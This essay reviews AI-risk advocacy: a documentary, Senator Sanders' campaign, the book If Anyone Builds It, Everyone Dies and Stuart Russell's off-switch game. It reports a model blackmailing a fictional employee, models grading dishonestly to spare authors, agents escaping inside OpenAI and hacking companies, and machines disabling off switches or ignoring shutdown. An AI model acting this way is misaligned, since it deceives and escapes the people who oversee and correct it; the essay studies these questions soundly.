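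He interviews them roughly by camp. Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc* describes how the first interviewees tell him that a superintelligence will have no use for humans, so he goes looking for more hopeful views. The pessimists include Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, and Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research non-profit. The optimists include the entrepreneurs Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon. Bender and Timnit Gebru are among those who speak for AI ethics, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei speak for the companies. Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Musk agreed but never turned up.

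The trailer, which features Ladish prominently, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A trailer takes only a couple of minutes to watch, though, and viewers don't hear anyone's argument.

The casting drew the angriest criticism. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026), a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accused Roher of treating people with very different expertise as equals. The review's examples include the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Yudkowsky, described there as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Weiss-Blatt also thought the film made extreme people look moderate by leaving out their past proposals, including Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes and a 20-year halt to AI development.

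The complaint about missing background is reasonable, since viewers would judge a speaker differently if they knew what he wanted governments to do. The complaint about expertise is weaker, because Weiss-Blatt doesn't mention four people in a cast list on a page about *The AI Doc*: Bengio, Sutskever, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. With them included, the worried side has at least as much scientific standing as the others.

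Weiss-Blatt's criticism that the film leaves claims unchallenged is better supported. Roher asks about an experiment in which Anthropic's model blackmailed a fictional employee, and Ladish tells him that the model "learned to do that on its own". Ladish doesn't mention that the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts to build a situation that pushed the model towards blackmail. The result is still interesting, because nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but it is much less frightening than viewers would suppose.

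The same experiment did even better on YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about it that did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. AI safety groups have also begun paying established creators to cover the subject, but Spartz's video shows that the most alarming version of a finding can draw millions of views on the platform even without a sponsor.

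Other reviewers disagreed about whether Roher had been fair. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, thought he had been too soft on both extremes, the doomers and those who want AI developed as fast as possible. A viewer writing for NYU SPS found the film balanced. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called it "a brilliant piece of work" in *Movie Review*, but thought the optimists had somewhat fooled Roher.

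These reviewers mostly judged how well the film balanced people who fear AI with people who welcome it. The film could do well by that standard and still give a narrow picture of AI safety, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and spends the day testing models doesn't fit easily into either group.

### Senator Sanders chooses his experts

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, released a video in March 2026 in which AI researchers warn him about superhuman AI. It opens with Yudkowsky telling him that AI will kill humanity, and Ladish appears in it too. The Philadelphia Inquirer called it viral. (Another Sanders video from that month, an interview with the chatbot Claude about privacy, had over two million views, according to Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026).)

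Unlike a podcast host, who mostly wants a good conversation, a senator also wants support for a policy. VTDigger's *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders went there in February to talk to industry leaders, with a focus on workers and the economy. According to *‘Slow this thing down’*, a report on his office's website, he and Representative Ro Khanna declined to name the executives they had met, so the public saw the researchers who were worried about extinction but not the executives who might have disagreed with them.

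Sanders later chose speakers with more conventional credentials. In April he held a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat from AI, with Tegmark and other scientists from the United States and China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) called it a rare cross-border discussion. By September he was hosting Hinton, according to Common Dreams. The message at these events was still that AI could escape human control.

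Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna, a sociologist, objected to this. Their *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) described the April panel as the latest stop on the senator's "descent into doomerism". In *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, one of the panellists instead praised him for speaking clearly about extinction when he had no need to. Supporters of the cause may come to worry that it is tied to one politician, as has happened with other causes.

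On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Private conversations probably did more to persuade him than anything he later filmed, including the March video with researchers. He was already talking about loss of control before he made that video. In remarks quoted in *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*, he said that "very, very knowledgeable people" feared it, and that he had spoken to one of them that day.

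## A best-selling book: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, was the first best-seller about the dangers of superintelligence. Though it is a dense work of academic philosophy, it made the New York Times list of best-selling science books that August. Its most influential readers worked in technology. Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Bill Gates also recommended it, and Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015. By the end of that year, Musk and Altman had helped found OpenAI. The book probably did more to reach people who could build or fund AI than to reach the general public.

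Eleven years later, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a much wider readership, hoping to rally "key decision-makers and regular people". They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die, and they add that they are not exaggerating. They claim that nobody is close to knowing how to make a safe superintelligence, not that making one is impossible.

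### Grown, not designed

The argument starts with the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". A modern model is a neural network containing hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers. The numbers start out random, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to improve the results. Nobody chooses the final numbers, and researchers mostly can't tell what they do. When one chatbot threatened a New York Times reporter and another called itself "MechaHitler", the engineers had no faulty line of code to delete.

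In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier thought this could just as easily be reassuring. Like Patel, Collier stressed that developers train the most capable systems on human writing. So far, when systems have misbehaved, their motives have not been very alien. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage, sounded like a jealous ex-girlfriend, and developers have since made that kind of hostility very rare. Collier also pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would build AI by hand.

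Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. As Sabien understands it, Yudkowsky always thought that a machine would be very hard to make safe even if people understood every part of it. On this view, growing the machine makes the problem worse because people understand it less. Sabien added that the book's online supplement discusses the point about human writing at length.

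The reply is consistent, but it makes the chapter on growing AI less important than a new reader would think. If Yudkowsky would be nearly as pessimistic about a hand-built AI, most of his pessimism must come from the later steps.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares think training will give an AI goals, but not the ones its developers intended. A system that tries another plan when the first one fails will do better on hard tasks than one that gives up, so training favours persistence. This persistence is roughly what they mean by "wanting", whether or not the machine feels anything. But training only rewards results, and many different goals can lead to the same good results. They compare training to evolution, as Yudkowsky had done on Bankless, this time using the human taste for sugar, which led people to invent sweeteners with almost no calories.

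The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the authors never establish that a capable AI must come to want anything. A 2026 repost of the review included new evidence against this. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative verdict would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time. When told that a positive verdict would lead to punishment, they gave positive verdicts 3% of the time.

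The models apparently had a goal other than grading accurately, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But sparing someone a punishment is a very human goal, so the result is better evidence that AI systems acquire goals than that those goals will be alien.

MacAskill raised a more practical objection, that developers can test a model in a wide variety of situations before relying on it. The authors reply that nobody can test the most important situation, in which the AI could defeat humanity. An AI that could not yet do so might behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do once it could.

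### A fight that people would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a superintelligence would have reason to get rid of people and would succeed. They write that a future full of flourishing people would not be the best way to serve an AI's strange goals, so an AI would no more create one than people would make sure their houses contained a prime number of stones. They then answer several hopeful suggestions, including that an AI might trade with people, keep them as pets or not care enough to kill them. Three chapters of fiction describe how a takeover could happen.

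Collier's main objection is about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the TIME article's claim that humanity gets no second try, which makes most sense if AI leaps from manageable to unbeatable. Most safety researchers expect more gradual progress. Even AI 2027, a well-known and fairly extreme forecast, predicts that several competing AIs will grow more dangerous over years, with plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving. Collier says the book spends only two sentences on the idea of a sudden leap, both in the introduction, and doesn't defend it.

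Yudkowsky responded that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, wrote a longer rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials). In a comment on the rebuttal, Collier admitted to using too extreme a version of the idea, but still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it.

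Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a similar objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thinks there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence, and that most of the effort should go into using them.

MIRI's defenders say that current safety research is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if researchers will have help from AI systems that are nearly as capable as people. The book's argument seems weakest here. Gradual progress would give people practice and better tools. It wouldn't remove the danger, because there would still be a first AI able to defeat humanity, but showing that the practice and tools might not be enough falls far short of showing that everyone would die.

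### The ban

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, as Yudkowsky had in TIME, that governments should stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They propose a worldwide treaty that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands of GPUs to train their largest models. Yudkowsky and Soares might allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

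MacAskill objected that the proposed ban was "extremely unlikely to happen", in a passage of his review quoted in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also thought a badly implemented ban could do harm. If it stopped only the leading companies, the others would catch up, leaving more competitors if the race resumed before anyone had solved alignment. And he thought the proposal distracted people from technical and policy work they could do now.

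MIRI has answered partly with practical work. According to MIRI (2025), its governance researchers published a draft international agreement and follow-up posts on why they think countries could enforce it. A reader replying to MacAskill argued more bluntly that small measures are only enough if they add up to a delay of decades or a safe AI, so it makes sense to propose something that would work.

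Governments might pass a partial ban instead of the worldwide one in the book, and MacAskill's worry about competitors catching up applies only to the partial ban.

### The launch

Little, Brown published the book on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition had a calmer subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. MIRI had been preparing for more than a year. Soares announced the book in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* and asked supporters to order early, because pre-orders count towards first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the best-seller list. At one point before publication, the book had about 5,000 pre-orders.

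The book's title made endorsements unusually valuable. One reader discussing *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought the title would make people check whether the authors were cranks, and that praise from well-known people who were not cranks was one of the quickest ways to reassure them. The endorsers included Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and a retired three-star general. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also praised the book, so it appealed to people in more than one political camp.

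Praise for the book did not always mean agreement with its thesis. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, wrote that the issue demanded attention. Both statements are consistent with putting the risk at 5%.

The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks are only a rough guide to the book's reach, because they partly reflect the efforts of people who already cared about the subject. In a later newsletter, MIRI (2026) told supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help. Total sales are hard to establish. MIRI said in December 2025 that the costs of producing and promoting the book had far exceeded any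 income from it.

The publicity probably reached many more people than the book did. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and appeared with popular hosts such as Ezra Klein and Hank Green. MIRI counted millions of views. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the book was available in seven other languages by mid-2026. The same update mentioned a survey of people's views before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, which is better evidence than sales.

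Some evidence suggests that the book reached politicians. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, though MIRI didn't name them or point to anything they had done as a result. Representative Brad Sherman also held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. This is better evidence than the laughter that followed the TIME article.

### What the reviewers thought

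Reviewers in the general press disagreed sharply. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari said anyone who cares about the future should read the book's arguments. Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual, and Grace Byron, in the Washington Post, said it felt like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

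Some of these reviewers judged the book mainly on its tone or by instinct. Steven Levy of Wired, for example, wrote that his gut feeling was that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure. Kelsey Piper thought this sort of reviewing missed the point, and wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that when a book's central claim is that we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

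The title was still putting some readers off a year later. The environmental writer Jeremy Williams called it hyperbolic at the start of his *Book review* (Williams, 2026) and said the book had not been on his reading list.

A second group of critics rejected the book's premise. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors were sincere but had failed to make a scientific case. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Chilson (2026) complained that the authors had made an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it required. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that the book's argument could not be falsified. They have a financial interest in the question because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work.

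People can check the consequences of the earlier steps in the book's argument, though nobody could observe its main prediction coming true and then write about it. Sabien argued that MIRI had predicted the deception and hacking that developers now see in their models. In a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July.

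Those incidents are good evidence that developers don't fully control what their systems pursue, but much weaker evidence that the first serious failure will kill everyone, since this one was serious and people survived to investigate it. Someone like Shlegeris could reasonably count it as one of the chances to learn.

The third group of reviewers were worried about AI but did not share the authors' certainty. Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers, though Collier noted that both were much less certain of its main premise. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris called the first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience. He thought the last part, about what to do, was "pretty bad", and he was not persuaded of the thesis. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore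 to read.

MacAskill was disappointed and said the arguments were worse than he had expected. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that includes ways of slowing AI down. Collier went further and recommended that newcomers read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, since these at least contained the real argument.

### One position or the whole field

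A reader could finish the book without learning how common these doubts are among people who worry about AI. Publishers Weekly noted that it contained very few opposing views. Yudkowsky and Soares mention more optimistic researchers but compare them to alchemists who thought they could turn lead into gold. Collier calls Yudkowsky the founder of the field but describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within it. People outside the field were more likely to know about Yudkowsky's founding role than about MIRI's isolation.

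Some readers, including the reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took the book as a guide to what the whole field believed. The reviewer had seen the 2023 extinction statement and expected Yudkowsky, as the founder of AI safety, to explain why so many experts were concerned. The book was a disappointment by that standard. But the statement's signatories had agreed on only one sentence, and Yudkowsky was defending a much stronger claim.

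Barnett and his colleagues chose the same target for a different reason. They acknowledged that "no single text" united the AI safety community, but they saw Yudkowsky as its central figure, so they answered his book. Refuting him would not refute MacAskill's position that even a 10% chance of losing control of the world would be an emergency.

In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill gave an example of the harm this confusion can do. In 2024 he tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety who already took the risk of a takeover very seriously and could have doubled the field's philanthropic funding. He failed because the potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor. This is only one anecdote, and the conversation took place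 before the book came out.

He also worried that readers who accepted the book's argument would give up, because they would think that only a decades-long international ban could save them and that it would never happen. Still, he was unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares were doing more harm than good by spreading their message. Collier was less willing to welcome the publicity for its own sake, because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and laws.

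People inside the field also misjudged one another's views. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote the reply to MacAskill, had taken MacAskill's short review to mean that governments should more or less let AI development happen. MacAskill said he did not believe that. After Shlegeris challenged him, Bensinger decided that he and MacAskill probably agreed on most of the important policy questions, including that governments should monitor computing power and that it would be valuable to have the option of slowing down. He complained that readers of the review would never have guessed this.

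Shlegeris replied that MIRI had made that choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares could have built their book around the weaker claims that MacAskill and many other researchers accept, but they centred it on near-certain extinction, so the reviewers argued about that.

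## Stuart Russell as an establishment voice

In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, Russell argued that the usual way of building AI would lead to disaster once the systems became powerful enough, though he did not say that everyone was going to die. He proposed a different way of building them.

Russell was also much harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky. He is a professor at Berkeley, and his textbook with Norvig has trained millions of students at more than 1,000 universities, according to Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for The Times of London when *Human Compatible* came out. Russell told Fortson that he was writing a new edition in which he would admit that they had "got it all wrong".

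Russell was an expert in AI, while few of the people giving such warnings in the press had worked on it. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quoted the summary of a lecture Russell had just given in Cambridge, which named Stephen Hawking, Musk and Gates as the sources of the "dire warnings" in the news. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) later said there was no particular reason to believe Hawking or Musk on the subject, since neither was an expert in it.

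In 2021 the BBC invited Stuart Russell to give the Reith Lectures, an annual radio series that began in 1948 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell (no relation). He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". People give a machine an objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. He said in an interview that this had worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do so little that people could foresee most of the results (InternetUA, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо*, 2026, in Ukrainian). It works badly in the wider world, because nobody can write down everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell's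 favourite comparison is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family.

In one of the book's examples, people ask a very powerful AI to cure cancer. It gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. In another, they ask it to make the oceans less acidic, and the chemical reaction it uses removes a quarter of the oxygen from the air. In both examples, the machine does what people told it to do, without malfunctioning or turning against anyone.

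Russell thinks that something similar has already happened on social media. Companies built algorithms to maximise revenue by getting people to click. The algorithms did this partly by promoting inflammatory posts, and Russell argues that they also changed users' preferences in ways that made their clicks easier to predict. He blamed the algorithms for helping to revive fascism, which may overstate their influence. But the example shows how a simple system can do harm without understanding people.

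The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker finds the disaster stories illogical. As Prospect summarised his objection, they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant.

The second half of this objection misses Russell's point. The AI in the cancer story might understand that nobody wanted tumours, but this would make no difference unless its objective included what people wanted. The first half is stronger, though the social media companies did deploy their algorithms to billions of people before anyone knew what the effects would be.

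Russell's alternative has three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Researchers express these principles mathematically as an "assistance game". A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the machine has only a set of guesses, each with a probability. The machine can't earn the reward without learning what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and hold back when it is unsure. The person also has a reason to teach it.

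### The off switch

Russell summarizes why a machine might resist being switched off with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even without a survival instinct, a robot whose only objective was to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, because someone might switch it off before it delivered the coffee.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with three colleagues, examines whether uncertainty could remove this reason. In the game, a machine considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the machine off. The machine wants the best result for the person but isn't sure what the action is worth to her.

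Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that switching off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The machine's choices are then worth, on average:

- **Acting alone:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to her:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

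Deferring is better by 4 on average, because it removes a one-in-five chance of losing 20. The machine lets her keep the switch because doing so serves its own objective, so nobody has to program obedience into it separately.

Real people make mistakes. If she gets it wrong with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth:

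0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If her choices are no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth only 2, and the machine does better by ignoring her.

The machine's confidence matters as well. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, acting alone would be worth 9.7 and deferring would be worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It would then defer only to someone who made mistakes less than about 2% of the time.

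The general rule covers any set of beliefs. Let *U* be the action's value to the person and π(*U*) the probability that she allows an action of that value. The machine should defer when

E[π(*U*) × *U*] > max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the machine thinks possible. The left side is the value of waiting for her decision, and the right side is the best the machine can do without her. Someone who never errs allows the action exactly when it isn't harmful, so the left side becomes the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. That can never be less than the right side. It is strictly greater whenever the machine thinks that the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

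A designer can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want would be useless. Nor should every machine defer to everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child turn it off.

### Criticism of the assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out an important limitation of their game, which is that the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision about the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

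Other researchers have questioned details of the original analysis of human error, which described the machine's beliefs with a bell curve and people's mistakes with one particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called both assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out what the machine would do without them. Later work showed that the main result also requires that consulting a human carry no penalty. In the example above, even a perfect adviser adds only 4, so the machine would act alone if the penalty for consulting her were greater than that.

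Carey (2017) made a more damaging criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, written with MIRI's support. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical framework behind assistance games. Carey argued that a machine can be uncertain about what people want and still be wrong in a way it never considers.

In Carey's example, there is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers put a plus sign where a minus sign belonged. In the worst case, the faulty machine calculates that a plan is worth 54 to the person when its actual value is -50. The person tells the machine to shut down, but it continues because it calculates that going ahead is better under every possibility it considers. The guarantee can therefore fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch.

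Carey found that programming the machine to obey a shutdown command solved the problem in the simplest version of the game, but it didn't help if the machine could avoid the situations in which the shutdown button worked.

Russell has also helped to find weaknesses in the result. With him as a co-author, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. They imagined an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

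| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should say no on the old system, where the average payoff is −1, and yes on the new one, where it is +2. This gives an overall average payoff of 1. But the code for the old system can do little harm, so the assistant can run it without asking and ask only about the riskier code, which raises the average to 1.75. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational, because this benefits her.

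This is harmless when the stakes are a few files, but the same paper also found, more worryingly, that a machine never needs to defer to a person if it already knows everything relevant that she knows. A superintelligence would know far more than people about most things, so it would have a reason to defer only while people knew something about their own wishes that it had not learned. Giving the person more information doesn't reliably help, since Garber and colleagues found cases where this made the machine defer less.

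Uncertainty still gives a machine a reason to accept correction, and none of these critics showed otherwise. But that reason holds only if the machine is designed correctly, the people correcting it are competent, and it still has something to learn, and nobody can guarantee all three conditions for a superintelligence.

Researchers are still working on the idea. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats what a person tells a machine about her preferences as a signal the machine must interpret. Others have applied assistance games to chatbots. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), the assistant keeps a list of plain-language guesses about what the user wants and updates their probabilities during the conversation. This made its behaviour fit users' preferences better in three kinds of task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive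 Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same framework to help an assistant decide when to ask for clarification. These advances are useful, but they concern assistants that people can already switch off.

### The four Reith Lectures

The BBC broadcast Russell's lectures in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. He gave each one in a different place, then took questions from the broadcaster Anita Anand and the audience.

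Russell gave the opening lecture, "The biggest event in human history", at the British Library, with Bostrom in the audience. The event was the arrival of general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn to do anything people can. He thought it could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. He also explained why fixed objectives would make it dangerous, and dismissed machine consciousness as irrelevant. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a short summary of the series, he said it was silly to blame corporations for maximising profit when people had written the rules that corporations follow.

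Prospect's writer wondered why anyone would want a single machine that could design bridges, cook dinner and run an election, when separate tools could do these jobs. Russell had already told Fortson that the distinction between narrow and general AI was less reassuring than it sounded, because progress on narrow tools feeds into general-purpose AI. Yann LeCun, for example, set out to make a computer read handwriting and ended up helping to solve several other problems.

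The second lecture, in Manchester, was about weapons that find, choose and kill people without human supervision, which don't require superintelligence. Russell's main fear was that they would become cheap enough for anyone to buy. He had already made this case in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down student protesters. Russian commentators said that the technology was thirty years away, but a Turkish company built such a weapon three weeks later. Russell was still hopeful about a ban, since countries had agreed treaties on chemical weapons, land mines and blinding lasers.

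Several people in the audience at Russell's Manchester lecture knew the military side of the subject better than he did. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott timed the broadcast and found that Russell spoke for almost 43 minutes, while ten audience members shared about seven. An air commodore, the head of a British defence laboratory's AI work and a director of Fujitsu's defence business had nearly five of those minutes between them, which left them little time to challenge a whole lecture.

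Scott, who teaches at De Montfort University, thought the BBC had advertised a talk about AI in warfare but broadcast a case against one type of weapon. Russell didn't discuss supply lines or battle planning, where armies are more likely to use AI. Scott also thought it naive to stop researching autonomous weapons, because rivals would continue and nobody would learn how to defend against them. Still, he didn't think Russell was wrong about the danger.

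In the third lecture, on work, Russell defended John Maynard Keynes's idea that technology can cause lasting unemployment, using house painters as an example. If the only brushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take so long that nobody could afford it, and there would be no house painters. Wider brushes would make painting affordable and create jobs. But once every house had all the paint it needed, still wider brushes would put painters out of work. Russell thought general-purpose AI would push almost every industry past that point. He expected the gains to go mostly to the rich and knew of no short-term remedy except redistribution.

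Russell didn't think money would be enough, though. He had told Fortson that a universal basic income was "an admission of failure", and that society needed serious research into what makes a life fulfilling.

Russell gave the last of his Reith Lectures at the National Innovation Centre for Data, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). The European Union had once asked him whether it could turn Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into real ones. He had replied that they were illogical and unworkable, and he offered his own three principles instead. He thought companies would have a financial reason to follow them, because a disaster would be expensive. But companies also gain from being first, so he wanted codes of conduct as well.

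APC, an international network concerned with technology and social justice, found this ending too optimistic. It expected rivalry between the United States and China to hinder cooperation, and pointed out that most poorer countries have little say in how AI is managed. It also doubted that machines would soon reflect everyone's needs when governments and companies often fail to.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

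Russell and Yudkowsky agree about much of the problem. Both expect AI to become far more capable than people, and both think that a powerful machine with the wrong objective would win any conflict with humans and that the people building AI have no adequate plan. Russell compared the field to a bus speeding towards a cliff. He also told Fortson that there might be no "do-overs", which is close to Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets no second try.

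Russell and Yudkowsky differ more about how likely disaster is and what to do about it. Yudkowsky thinks everyone on Earth will almost certainly die unless governments stop the technology. Russell thinks AI could bring a "golden age" if researchers rebuild it on better foundations. In 2019 he expected superintelligence within his children's lifetime, perhaps 70 or 80 years, but said he was probably wrong about the date. He also expected it to arrive through steady progress rather than a sudden leap, which would leave time for research.

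Russell's optimism depends on designers being able to give a machine the objective they choose. His first principle specifies that objective, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training can't reliably give a machine that objective or any other. If they are right, a company could adopt all three of his principles and still not know how to build a machine that followed them.

Fortson raised a simpler version of this objection, asking why a vastly superior machine would go on serving people. Russell answered that people were wrong to assume machines would treat humans as humans had treated other species, and that nobody knew how to make a conscious machine. This answer is weak because, by his own account, a machine doesn't need to be conscious to pursue the wrong objective.

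Russell could reply that he is not defending current training. He thinks the field's foundations are wrong, which is a more radical view than his manner suggests. In this respect he is closer to Yudkowsky than to a company that hopes to make today's systems safe with more testing. The real disagreement is whether researchers can find a better method in time.

They can also support similar policies for now. In 2023 both wanted companies to stop training more powerful systems, though only Russell signed the pause letter. A pause complements a research programme if the research needs more time than the companies are likely to allow.

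### Russell's warnings in 2026

Russell's warnings have become more urgent as AI has advanced. In June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* ("AI expert Russell warns of human extinction", 2026).

In the October interview, Russell discussed OpenAI's decision not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about the model's goals. He said that perfect alignment was unattainable and that he regretted having used the term "value alignment" in 2014. He was repeating the argument of *Human Compatible* that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning, because nobody can tell it exactly. InternetUA's headline reported that it was impossible to align AI fully with human interests, which a reader could easily mistake for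 despair.

By November he was also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year people might be able to remove these models' safeguards and use them to make biological weapons. Nobody can recall software once it has spread, so he suggested building a permanent security lock into chips at the factory. This is much milder than Yudkowsky's plan to track every GPU and shut down the large clusters, but both men have concluded that governments can control chips more easily than software.

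In the same interview he repeated his proposal for machines that remain uncertain about their goals. He added that when such a machine lacks information, it should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's. This matters because a machine that learned only what its user wanted might help that user build a weapon.

### Less attention or different attention

It is hard to say whether Russell received less attention than Yudkowsky because he was more moderate, since their timing also differed. The BBC broadcast four hours of Russell's lectures in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, while Yudkowsky's interviews and TIME article appeared when ChatGPT was being widely discussed. If the timing had been reversed, Russell might have attracted much more attention and Yudkowsky little. Russell was still prominent enough for TIME to include him, along with Yudkowsky, in its 2023 list of influential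 people in AI.

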